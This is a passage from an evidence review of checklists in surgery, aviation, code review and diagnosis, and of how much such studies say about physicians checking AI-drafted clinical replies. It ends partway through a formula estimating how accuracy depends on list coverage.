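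On balance, published studies still suggest that surgical checklists help. A July 2026 review of heart surgery, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, links them to fewer complications and deaths. But more reviews of the same studies will not settle the Ontario dispute, because too few of those studies describe how teams went through the list. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covered 300 studies, and only 38% of them described this at all.

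### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To test whether the checklist reduces harm, researchers would need to observe whether teams carry out each item and use random assignment to vary how often they do. Observation alone could mislead because careful teams and low-risk patients go together, as in the Dutch hospital. One trial could randomly assign hospitals to a mandate alone, a mandate with training, or the same training without the checklist. If poor execution explains the Ontario results, teams with both the mandate and training should carry out more items, and deaths and complications should fall further among their patients. If outcomes stay the same even where observers see teams carrying out the items, the checklist itself does little. The group with training alone would show whether the checklist adds anything to better teamwork. The checklist is already national policy in many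 countries, so it is hard to find hospitals that could go without it.

Tracing each checklist item to the harm it is meant to prevent would also help. An antibiotics item should first improve the timing of antibiotics and then reduce infections, with little effect on unrelated complications. In *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) set out to test whether careful use of the checklist improves care and thereby reduces complications.

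*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Croatian hospital raised the completeness of its checklist forms from 78% to 95% through a letter from the director, meetings and an audit. The letter alone brought it to 86%. The researchers counted answers on paper, so we can't tell whether staff did more of the checks or only filled in more of the form.

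### What carries over to a person reviewing an AI draft

Both sides of the dispute value the checklist for its effect on teams. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep it because it improves team dynamics, and Haynes and Gawande say they designed it to strengthen communication. The 2022 review found that the checklist was more clearly linked to communication and safety culture than to complications and deaths. A physician who reviews AI drafts alone gets none of these benefits.

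The factual items carry over better. The antibiotics item reminds the team of a step that is easy to forget, and they can check whether it was done and correct a lapse before the incision. An item that has the physician compare the doses in an AI draft with the patient's chart works in much the same way. But antibiotics are a known step in most operations, and earlier trials had shown that they prevent infections. An AI draft can contain errors that the author of the checklist did not foresee, so the list will probably cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

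None of the surgical results can be converted into an error detection rate. Haynes and colleagues report that complications fell by 36%, but their study counted injuries, not mistakes or false alarms, so it doesn't show what share of errors teams caught. A clinic that uses AI drafts can measure detection and false alarms more directly by planting errors in a sample of drafts and comparing reviewers with and without a checklist. The share of boxes ticked is an unreliable measure, since Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance while deaths and complications barely changed.

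## Checklist fatigue and false ticks: observation in cockpits and operating rooms

Nobody watched what staff in Ontario's operating rooms did before they ticked the surgical checklist. Researchers elsewhere have observed checklist use from the spare seat in airline cockpits and through cameras in an operating room. They saw people answer items without looking, and they found that records listed almost twice as many completed items as the video showed. All of this evidence is indirect, since the people observed were checking aircraft and patients rather than AI output.

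### Sixty flights seen from the jumpseat

For his NASA study with Dismukes, the airline pilot Ben Berman rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. After studying each airline's manual, he noted every departure from it that he could see, however small. The researchers call these departures deviations rather than errors because a pilot who delays a routine call to answer air traffic control may be doing the right thing.

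Berman recorded 899 deviations, 194 of them involving checklists. Some of the examples below come from *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), the researchers' shorter account for pilots.

| What the crew did | Times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worked straight from the list without first setting up the aircraft from memory | 48 | In one descent procedure, this drops a scan of the flight instruments that the list does not repeat |
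| Answered without looking, or gave a wrong answer | 43 | A captain looking down at his flight bag said "Closed" while a cargo door was open |
| Left out an item or did only part of it | 42 | Pilots checked the hydraulic pump switches but not the pressure gauges |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | A captain called for the taxi list as the aircraft neared a runway intersection |
| Went through the list from memory | 17 | The monitoring pilot did not read from the card |
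| Failed to call for the list | 13 | In ten of these cases the other pilot suggested it |

Crews did most of their checks properly. A flight averaged 3.2 checklist deviations, and one airline's ten lists contained 197 items, or about one deviation for every 60 items. Pilots can make several kinds of error on each item, so Dismukes and Berman put the deviation rate per opportunity at well under 1%. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations of all kinds had no visible consequence.

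But someone corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations (14%), and ten of these were lists that one pilot had forgotten to call for. Excluding forgotten lists, the share falls to 18 of 181, or 10%. A colleague can notice that nobody has called for a list, but cannot tell by listening whether a pilot who says "Set" has looked.

Berman could not tell whether the second pilot missed a lapse or chose to say nothing. Deference may explain some of the silence, because captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12% of those that captains made.

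A second checklist does not always catch what the first one missed. On one flight the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and the crew then ran two checklists that covered the same panel without noticing the error. A similar lapse killed 121 people in August 2005, when a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedure and again on two checklists, and then passed out from lack of oxygen. On the 60 flights, crews and others corrected 32 of the 62 cases in which a pilot had set up a system wrongly, so about half went uncorrected despite the checklists and every other safeguard.

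One man made these counts, with no second observer to test his reliability. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he could have missed a pilot who faced the correct panel but looked at the wrong item on it.

### Why pilots answer without looking

Degani and Wiener had already described many of these lapses in a qualitative study that Dismukes and Berman date to 1993. Pilots ran several items together, saw a wrongly set switch as correctly set, or did not check what a colleague had set. They also left lists unfinished, often after an interruption. Degani and Wiener criticized the design of many lists and wrote guidelines that many airlines adopted. Dismukes and Berman thought the lists they saw were considerably better designed, but pilots still skipped items, so poor design cannot be the whole explanation.

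Interruption cannot explain every omission, since in many cases Berman saw a pilot leave out an item when nothing had disturbed the crew. The 15 flights that were running late did not have significantly more deviations than the rest, although time pressure is a popular explanation and one that Dismukes and Berman use themselves. With so few late flights, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

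Berman and Dismukes attribute false ticks mainly to expectation. A pilot has usually set the switch a minute earlier and found it correct on many earlier flights. He may then answer from memory, and may be remembering an earlier flight, possibly from the same day. Or he may look at the switch and see what he expects to see, which they call "looking without seeing". One captain, asked about a valve that supplies air from the auxiliary power unit, looked at its switch and answered "On" when it was off. With enough practice, the spoken answer may also become so automatic that the pilot doesn't realise he has not looked.

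Dismukes and Berman describe these explanations as "somewhat speculative", which is fair, because an observer can count wrong answers but can't see what caused them. The explanation from expectation fits a reviewer of AI drafts better than the one from memory, since she did not write the draft. If the doses in the last hundred drafts were correct, she has good reason to expect the doses in the next one to be correct too.

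### Records and video of the same operations

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared electronic checklist records with video and sound recordings of the same 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. For each operation, a nurse had ticked off a 28-item version of the WHO list in the electronic record. When reviewing the recordings, the researchers counted an item as done if somebody said it aloud during the right pause. By that measure the teams did 47% of the items (95% confidence interval 43 to 50), while the records showed 89% as done (84 to 94).

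The records showed far more items than the video at every pause. Before anaesthesia, the video showed 40% of the items and the records showed 80%. The figures were 47% and 95% before the incision, and 57% and 92% before the patient left the room. The final pause did not take place in nine operations, but only three records lacked it, so at least six records include a final pause that did not happen.

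Individual items differed far more than these averages. The table gives the share of operations in which each item appeared on video and the share in which it appeared in the record. For the final pause, each share counts only the operations in which that source showed a pause.

| Item | Pause | Video | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | Before anaesthesia | 100% | 87% |
| Risk that the patient inhales stomach contents | Before anaesthesia | 67% | 69% |
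| Antibiotics needed or not | Before anaesthesia | 11% | 69% |
| Risk of heavy bleeding | Before anaesthesia | 4% | 69% |
| Pulse oximeter working | Before anaesthesia | 2% | 80% |
| Patient's identity, again | Before the incision | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | Before the incision | 69% | 91% |
| Team introductions | Before the incision | 7% | 96% |
| Patient positioned correctly | Before the incision | 0% | 96% |
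| Name of the procedure | Before the patient leaves | 94% | 100% |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count | Before the patient leaves | 42% | 100% |
| Equipment problems | Before the patient leaves | 8% | 95% |

Many of these gaps are checks that staff did silently or early, not false ticks. Staff checked the pulse oximeter without saying so. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon closed the wound, which was too early for the researchers' definition and perhaps too early to be safe. When they discussed the patient's position, it was before the anaesthetic. The 47% therefore underestimates how many checks staff carried out, but it is a fair estimate of how many they shared with the team at the intended moment.

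Nurses recorded team introductions in 43 operations, and the researchers heard them in three. This discrepancy is harder to explain away because introductions can't be made silently, although the team members might have introduced themselves earlier in the day.

The pattern of ticks also raises doubts. In 31 records, all five of these items from the first pause were ticked, and in the other 14, none were: stomach contents, antibiotics, bleeding, scans on display and the anaesthesia machine. On video, how often people mentioned each item varied widely. Someone mentioned the risk from stomach contents in 30 operations, and the scans in one. Nurses would produce this pattern of ticks if they ticked the section as a block.

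The item about stomach contents also shows that matching averages are weak evidence that records are accurate. The subject was raised in 67% of operations according to the video and 69% according to the records, but the two sources agreed about individual operations only 58% of the time. Two unrelated sources with those totals would agree 56% of the time, so a reader could learn almost nothing from a tick about whether anyone had raised the subject.

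The study covered one operating room and almost only planned daytime surgery, so the exact percentages won't hold elsewhere, but the discrepancy also occurs outside Copenhagen. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. They concluded that staff went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not.

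### Which pauses and items teams skip

Surgical teams neglect the final pause most. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the list in more than 90% of cases but carried out the final pause in fewer than half. Compliance was highest for the pause before the incision. The audit from Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, cites an extreme case from New Zealand, where teams used the first part of the list in 99% of operations and the last part in 2% (Vogts, Hannam and Merry, 2011).

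The Nepalese hospital itself appeared to do far better, with more than 83% of the items in the final pause ticked in planned operations. But its auditors took this figure from old files, and the Danish comparison gives reason to distrust such figures.

*Enhancing Surgical Safety* (Jayasuriya, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 102 operations at a hospital in Sri Lanka. Staff had fully completed the checklist for 35 of them, and an auditor who saw only the paper would have passed all 35. But staff had filled in only 14 of those lists at the right times. On some of the others, they had completed all three parts before the anaesthetic, including the sponge count, although no sponges had been used yet.

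Teams tend to neglect the checklist items that require them to talk to each other. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* covered 304 operations in Sudan over two rounds. Team introductions rose from 22% to 42% between rounds, while checks of the anaesthesia machine stood at about 99% in both. Anaesthetists have to check the machine with or without a list, so the high figure is weak evidence of what the list added.

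None of these studies tested why teams drop the final pause. It may be because people turn to other things once they think the work is done. In Copenhagen, 86% of those present had stopped their other tasks for the first pause, 77% for the second and 66% for the third. A reviewer of an AI draft uses the checklist at a similar moment, when the text already looks finished and the next one is waiting.

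### Possible causes of checklist fatigue

*CORESS Feedback* (Corbett, 2025), a collection of incidents from a British confidential reporting system for surgery, describes a patient whose heart stopped on the ward four days after a valve operation. Staff took considerably longer to restart it because the leads for external pacing were missing from the resuscitation trolley. Someone had ticked them as present that morning, and nobody had removed them since. The person who reported the case blamed checklist fatigue, in which people pay less attention to items when checklists are long or frequent, or when they rarely find a problem. Ward staff said the list was complicated, took too long and seemed unnecessary because nothing was usually wrong.

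Those explanations point to different remedies. A shorter list would help if length is the problem, but not if people skip a check because it has never found a fault.

Length is the most common complaint. One of the Norwegian staff Palm and Braut interviewed said that everyone knows the questions and that an overly long list "may just become tiring". In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), hospital staff in Basel said much the same and objected to irrelevant topics when they were in a hurry. The *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* advises writers to consider a break after ten items or fewer.

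All of this is opinion or advice, and the few measurements do not clearly support it. In the cockpit, deviations rose roughly in proportion to the number of checklist items in a phase of flight, so crews were about as careful with each item when there were many. In Copenhagen, teams completed 40% of the 15 items at the longest pause and 57% of the five items at the shortest. Counting the nine operations without a final pause as failures lowers the 57% to 45%, which removes most of the difference. Longer checklists take more time, but it is unproven whether they also lower the attention paid to each item.

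Repetition is the second possible cause, since it could lead people to recite a checklist instead of reading it. Dismukes and Berman argue that a pilot who has run a list many times finds it cumbersome to read each line. They counted 17 lists done from memory but did not measure the cause. If repetition alone dulled attention, pilots new to their aircraft or seat should have deviated less than the others, but they deviated about as often. However, only 20 of the 109 observations were of such pilots, and their inexperience may have offset any advantage from having repeated the lists less.

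People stop looking when a check almost never finds a fault, and this is the explanation that matters most for AI output. The ward staff's remark about the trolley is testimony to this. So is *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue*, in which Datt (2024), who runs heart-lung machines, admits to sometimes paying too little attention to the checklist, especially when there is time to spare.

The closest measurement comes from a different cockpit duty. The monitoring pilot must call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and a chime also sounds then. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call or made it late about a third of the time. They suspect this is partly because the chime is reliable and partly because the call falls within a few busy seconds. Nobody varied how often the chime failed, so the size of the effect of its reliability is unknown.

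Duplication of other checks has somewhat better support. The most frequent checklist deviation in the NASA study was merging two passes into one, and one of the lists repeated almost everything the pilots had just done from memory. Crews also merged the passes most of the time when they used the list for the start of the approach, which suggests that the problem lies more with the procedure than with particular pilots. Berman and Dismukes add that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within minutes.

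Yet the Danish teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud at each of the first two pauses in all 45 operations. People will evidently repeat a check, at least when a mistake would be as serious as operating on the wrong patient.

The evidence about checklists imposed from above is almost entirely testimony. In another of Corbett's cases, a surgeon removed the wrong skin lesion from a woman whose cancer was close by. The hospital had introduced a new briefing the week before, after an inspection, and because it was unfamiliar, it delayed an operating list that was already late. Staff had filled in the form beforehand "to save time" and recorded the site as marked when it was not. The new briefing may have contributed to the error, but so did having a surgeon who had expected to spend the day in clinic.

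Palm and Braut's interviewees also mention that nobody used the completed lists for follow-up. Staff have little reason to fill in a list carefully if they know that no one will read it.

A study of children's surgery suggests that having an audience during a check also matters. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers followed 484 checklists and counted how many of six items staff spoke aloud. A parent could be expected to know the answer to each item, such as the child's weight or allergies. Staff spoke a median of five items when parents were present and two when they were not. Parents' attendance was not randomized, so operations without them may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and someone who works through a list alone at a screen has no audience either.

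### The case for habit

Habit can also make checks more reliable. Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they receive clearance to land, as a reminder to themselves, but this works only if they look at the switch before touchdown. One pilot whom Berman watched made a habit of looking at it at 500 feet on every approach, so reaching that altitude served as his cue to check. Dismukes and Berman judged that this habit made the technique much more effective.

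Routine use of a checklist can also catch what people forget. On one flight, the captain forgot to tune his navigation radio to the landing system, and the crew noticed when they reached the radio item on the approach checklist. One of the Norwegian interviewees said that without the surgical checklist they would have overlooked many important things.

A checklist's value depends on which action becomes habitual. Crews that deviated from checklists more often before take-off also tended to do so more often during the rest of the flight (r = 0.54). One first officer pointed at each switch as he read out its item. Berman and Dismukes recommend this because it draws both pilots' eyes to the switch and slows the list a little. With repetition, looking at the switch becomes habitual along with giving the answer.

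A cockpit switch is always in the same place and has only a few positions, whereas the dose in an AI draft may appear in any sentence, and the correct value differs from patient to patient. A physician therefore can't build a reliable habit of glancing at a fixed spot. She could build a habit of opening the medication chart before reading the draft, which she can do the same way every time.

### What completion records can show about an AI output

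A clinic's software might require four ticked boxes before it sends an AI-drafted reply. Its log will then show 100% completion whether the physician opened the chart for every message or for none, because it records only that someone ticked the boxes.

Reviewers can sometimes tell from a log that a check did not happen. Someone who ticks four items within two seconds has no time to compare a dose with a chart. Sections that are always ticked together, like the five items in Copenhagen, also deserve a closer look. But a minute spent on the page does not prove that a physician did the check, since they may have been on the phone.

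Direct observation works less well for someone reviewing AI output alone than for a team in a cockpit or an operating room. Berman could hear answers and see heads turn, and Møller and colleagues could listen to a team. A lone reviewer checks in silence, and a camera can't show whether she is comparing two numbers or just looking at them. Even in the cockpit, looking at an item didn't guarantee reading it correctly, since the captain who misread the valve switch was looking straight at it.

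An honest tick also doesn't guarantee that the check could have found the error. Corbett describes a trainee surgeon who drew a smiling face on the upper abdomen of an upset four-year-old as the mark for an operation on her navel. The team went through its checks, but nobody compared the mark with the planned operation, and the trainee cut where the face was. If an item had required only that the site be marked, the team could have ticked it truthfully.

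A clinic that wants to know whether its physicians examine AI drafts therefore needs evidence that depends on the content of the draft. One example is the share of planted errors they catch, because an error such as a wrong dose is hard to catch without looking at it. The clinic would also need safeguards to keep the flawed drafts from reaching patients.

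## Experiments with checklists for checking code and diagnoses made by people

Several experiments have measured what reviewers catch with and without a checklist, mostly in work that people produced. Apart from a few trials of radiotherapy and radiography checklists on AI output, these experiments are the closest to the case of the physician with her four items, because each reviewer checks a finished piece of work alone. In the software experiments, reviewers check code that somebody else wrote, much as the physician checks an AI draft. In the medical experiments, they mostly recheck their own diagnoses, so they may be defending a conclusion as well as testing it.

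### Four groups reviewing the same code

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the program. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review code online. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. They read 160 lines of Java, written for the experiment, that registered users of a web service. The code contained two planted security flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

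The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups. The first got no special instruction. The second got an instruction that said the researchers were interested in security problems and defined a vulnerability. The third got the same instruction and a list of 22 questions, cut down from a 78-item list that the security foundation OWASP publishes. The fourth got the instruction and seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both lists included items on the two flaws. Reviewers answered each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and the software warned them if they tried to finish with items unanswered.

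| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| Instruction and 22-item list | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| Instruction and 7-item list | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

Braz and colleagues write that developers with the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw. The eight is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. In the three groups with the instruction, 84 people found at least one flaw and 33 found none. In the first group, 8 did and 25 didn't. The odds ratio is therefore:

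(84 ÷ 33) ÷ (8 ÷ 25) ≈ 8

As probabilities, the figures are 72% and 24%, a threefold difference. That is still a very large effect for a short instruction.

Neither list added anything statistically significant to it. The groups were small, though, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The tailored list led by 7 percentage points on MD5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 28 points. It had no lead on the password flaw.

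Braz and colleagues don't report false alarms, so it's unclear whether the instruction or the lists also made people object to sound code. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 quit before the end. If the long list drove away less patient reviewers, the results would make it look more effective than it is.

### What a list adds once the reviewer knows the goal

The average detection rate was 12% in the first group and 51% with the 22-item list, but the second group shows that the instruction alone can account for the whole rise. Without the second group, the researchers would probably have recommended the list. A fair test of a checklist therefore needs some reviewers who know what to look for but have no list.

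The instruction seems to have worked because developers without it were not focused on security. When asked why they had missed the password flaw, people in the first group most often said they had been attending to other matters, such as the structure and readability of the code. Three people in that group thought finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility. A one-sentence instruction can replace a checklist that only names a goal.

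In principle, a list can also direct reviewers to a particular place and supply knowledge they lack. Some reviewers described the first effect. One noticed what the program passed to the log only after an item prompted a second look, and eight reviewers said the list had made them recheck the code. But five others had spotted the password before they used the list, and the group's detection rate didn't rise.

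Lack of knowledge was the bigger obstacle with MD5. Most reviewers who had a checklist and still missed this flaw said they didn't know enough. One, who had judged MD5 a good choice during the review, wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". Such a reviewer can conscientiously follow an item about secure algorithms and still give the wrong answer. An item that named the unsafe algorithms would help, but only with the algorithms it named.

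Poor execution, Gawande's explanation for Ontario, may also account for some of the null result. A few developers said they read the list only after the review or ignored it. The warning about unanswered items could only make them complete the list, not look at the code again.

Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a clinic. Each participant did only one review, so the instruction was fresh. Its effect might fade by the hundredth draft, though a list that appears beside every draft would at least repeat it. The researchers also planted only security flaws, so they could not measure whether people who look for one kind of error overlook others. AI-drafted letters contain wrong doses, missing questions and outdated advice, and no single goal like "security" covers them all.

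### Lists and scenarios in software inspection

Since IBM introduced formal software inspections in the 1970s, researchers have compared inspectors who use a list of questions with inspectors who read "ad hoc", or without guidance. The best-known result comes from Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), who studied inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) reports that, in this earlier study, reviewers with a checklist found no more faults than ad hoc reviewers, while reviewers who followed scenarios found more than either. A scenario is a systematic procedure for finding a limited set of problems, such as requirements that nobody could test.

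That result suggests that reviewers gain more from knowing how to look than from knowing what to look for. Later findings are mixed. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) cite two experiments in which scenarios worked better than checklists and two that did not support explicit strategies. They add that reviewers seem to accept checklists more readily. In a study of undergraduates by Oladele and Adedayo, cited by Braz and colleagues, reviewers with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms.

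Akinola and Osofisan tested checklists with 20 computer science students in Nigeria. Each student inspected a 156-line Java program for matrix arithmetic that contained 18 planted errors. Ten had a checklist on the screen and ten did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in errors found, time taken or false alarms, and the researchers concluded that the two methods were equally good.

This conclusion rests on an odd analysis. The students worked separately, but the researchers sorted them on paper into teams of one, two, three and four, and then compared four team averages on each side. With so few numbers, only an enormous difference could have reached significance. They also published each student's results, which give a different picture:

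| Average per student | Ad hoc | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 46% | 33% |
| False alarms | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Minutes spent | 59 | 42 |

The students with the checklist found fewer errors, and a t-test on the 20 individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance would rarely produce a difference this large. They also stopped about 17 minutes sooner, although that difference is only borderline significant. Both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour, so the students with the checklist found fewer because they spent less time looking, not because the list slowed them down or confused them. Perhaps they felt they were finished once they had answered the last question. Nobody tested that explanation, and these were students inspecting code for the first time, but any reviewer given a list with a clear end could plausibly stop too early for the same reason.

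Akinola and Osofisan also repeat three common complaints about inspection lists. Many questions are too general, such as whether the document is correct. Many lists don't explain how to find the answer. And because people base the items on past defects, inspectors may miss whole classes of error that nobody has seen before. The third complaint applies fairly strongly to AI output, since a new model may make different mistakes from the one the list was written for.

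### A list that leads the reviewer through the code

If the problem is vague instructions on how to look, software could guide the reviewer step by step. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues built such a tool, tested it on professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India, and analyzed results from 67 of them. One group reviewed the code without a checklist. A second had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third used the tool, which had the same items but highlighted one class or method at a time, showed only the items that applied to it, and would not continue until the developer marked them as checked.

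The idea came from research on cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task uses. A guided list should give reviewers less to remember, leaving them more capacity to find defects. Each participant reviewed one small change and two large ones. The percentages below are average detection rates.

| | Ad hoc | List | Guided list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
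| First large change, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Second large change, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average time in total | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences are small and not statistically significant. The guided list did best on the small change, but that result comes from only three defects and 15 people. The lead was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for stress, hours worked and review time, though adjusting for time may be too strict because the guided list could work by making people take longer. On the second large change, developers with the ordinary list found more defects per hour than the ad hoc group. A few very slow reviewers account for part of the guided list's extra half hour. The median times were 42, 46 and 53 minutes.

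Developers with the ordinary list reported a lower cognitive load on the second large change, 4.7 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Surprisingly, though, people who reported a higher load on the small change found more defects. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues think that inexperienced reviewers had to make an effort to find anything. This is consistent with the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants most disliked the designs that were best at stopping them from following wrong advice. Making a review feel easier is therefore a doubtful aim for a checklist.

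The three groups each found so few of the 22 defects, about two or fewer on average, that the experiment provides little evidence about checklists. Most of the developers did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. On the large changes, they answered fewer than half of the questions testing their understanding of the code. Reviewers who don't understand what a method does can't judge whether it is wrong, whichever checklist item the software shows them.

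### General reminders about bias

Medical researchers have compared general and specific items more directly. AHRQ divides diagnostic checklists into process-focused ones, which are meant to make the clinician think more deliberately, and content-specific ones, which list steps, findings or possible diagnoses for a particular kind of case. A general list is appealing because the same card could be used for every patient.

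O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a card of this kind. Its name, SLOW, was itself a reminder, and each letter stood for a prompt:

- S: are you sure?
- L: look again at the data, at what is lacking and at what links together.
- O: consider the opposite.
- W: what is the worst case?

Doctors and medical students worked online through ten short cases, each designed to trigger a known bias, such as settling on the diagnosis that comes most easily to mind. Half of them had to go through the SLOW prompts after each case before continuing.

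The SLOW group did no better than the others, getting 2.8 cases right on average against 3.1, a difference well within chance. Only 76 of some 300 recruits gave usable answers, far fewer than the 168 people the researchers had planned for. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, which runs from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 cases better, excludes the improvement of one case in ten that the researchers had hoped for.

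The tool was meant to slow people down, but total time did not differ significantly either (24.5 minutes for the SLOW group and 22.7 for the others). O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them using SLOW. They liked it and felt it made them more careful. O'Sullivan and Schofield noticed that people rarely changed their answers, though slightly more often with SLOW, and that some made safer plans for the patient even when the diagnosis stayed wrong. The trial scored only whether answers were right, so it could have missed this kind of benefit. Even so, the contrast between the interviews and the trial suggests that a clinic can't reliably judge a checklist by asking its staff whether they find it useful.

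A second trial compared general and specific checklists. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) gave people reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) either a list of common biases or a list meant to bring relevant medical knowledge to mind. The bias list did not improve performance, even on cases into which the researchers had built a bias. The knowledge list did not reduce errors overall either, although the researchers thought checklists might help novices.

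### Lists of specific findings

An earlier trial by Sibbald and different colleagues had produced better results for a checklist of specific items. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 cardiology residents each read 12 difficult ECGs, gave their interpretation, and then checked it. For half of the ECGs, they saw an on-screen instruction only to check their interpretation silently. For the other half, they were instructed to identify six things in turn: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischemia (poor blood supply) and intervals.

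The first readings contained an average of 1.5 errors per tracing. Residents removed 0.27 errors per tracing (about 18%) with the six-item checklist and 0.04 (about 3%) with the plain prompt. These are net figures, because the researchers counted a wrong diagnosis added during the check as a new error. They did not report such additions separately, so the false alarm rate is unknown, but false alarms can't have cancelled out the gain.

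Checking took 32 seconds with the list and 21 without. The researchers also tracked the residents' eyes. Residents looked at 65% of the 12 leads (the views of the heart that make up an ECG) with the list and 55% with the prompt. With the list, they also made more short eye movements within a lead, as people do when they study detail. This is unusually good evidence for a checklist trial because the researchers recorded whether people looked as well as what they answered.

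Sibbald and colleagues concede that the extra time might explain the whole benefit. That seems unlikely, because residents spent 50% longer and corrected almost seven times as many errors. But the trial had only 16 residents from one programme, and the error-correction ratio is imprecise.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which clinicians examined a simulator that reproduces heart sounds and other signs, then reviewed their diagnosis with a list of specific signs. The list helped only when they could examine the simulator again, not when they worked from memory. According to AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, accuracy in that experiment rose modestly, from 46% to 51%. For a physician reviewing an AI draft, opening the patient's chart is the equivalent of examining the simulator again.

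The favourable evidence comes largely from one group of researchers. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of checklists, with mixed results. Two showed clear improvements. Both were Canadian cardiology studies, apparently the simulator experiment and an ECG trial by Sibbald's group. AHRQ reports that cardiology fellows in the ECG trial made 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. The third study found no difference from usual care. The fourth, in emergency departments, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting further diagnoses.

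A recent trial outside that group found no benefit from very specific items. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) asked 31 paediatricians in Spain's Balearic Islands to read ten children's ECGs and identify those that showed a risk of sudden cardiac death. Seventeen had a ten-item list, which they used during the reading, not afterwards. Many items gave an exact threshold and the diseases it pointed to. The paediatricians with the list caught 72.5% of the dangerous tracings, compared with 79.2% for those without it, and raised false alarms on 16.7% of the others, compared with 20.3%. Neither difference was significant.

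Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a list can't make up for a lack of expertise. Accuracy without the list was also higher than the roughly 65% they had planned for, which left less room for improvement.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

The other kind of specific list gives possible answers instead of things to examine. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 90 medical students in Berlin, who each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students had the list from the start, so they were not using it to check a finished diagnosis. The trial is still valuable because the researchers controlled what the list covered. It named 17 diseases but omitted the correct one for half of the cases. The researchers had warned the students that the correct diagnosis might not be listed.

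| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Same instruction, list with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| Same instruction, list without it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The general instruction made no significant difference, but the list made a large one if it included the correct answer. Students whose list lacked the answer took the longest and did slightly worse than students with no list, though the difference in performance could easily be due to chance. They were still more confident than students with no list. After adjustment for case difficulty, a list without the answer raised confidence about as much as a list with it.

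These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a list has to be. If c is the share of cases in which the list contains the right diagnosis, then:

accuracy with the list = 0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

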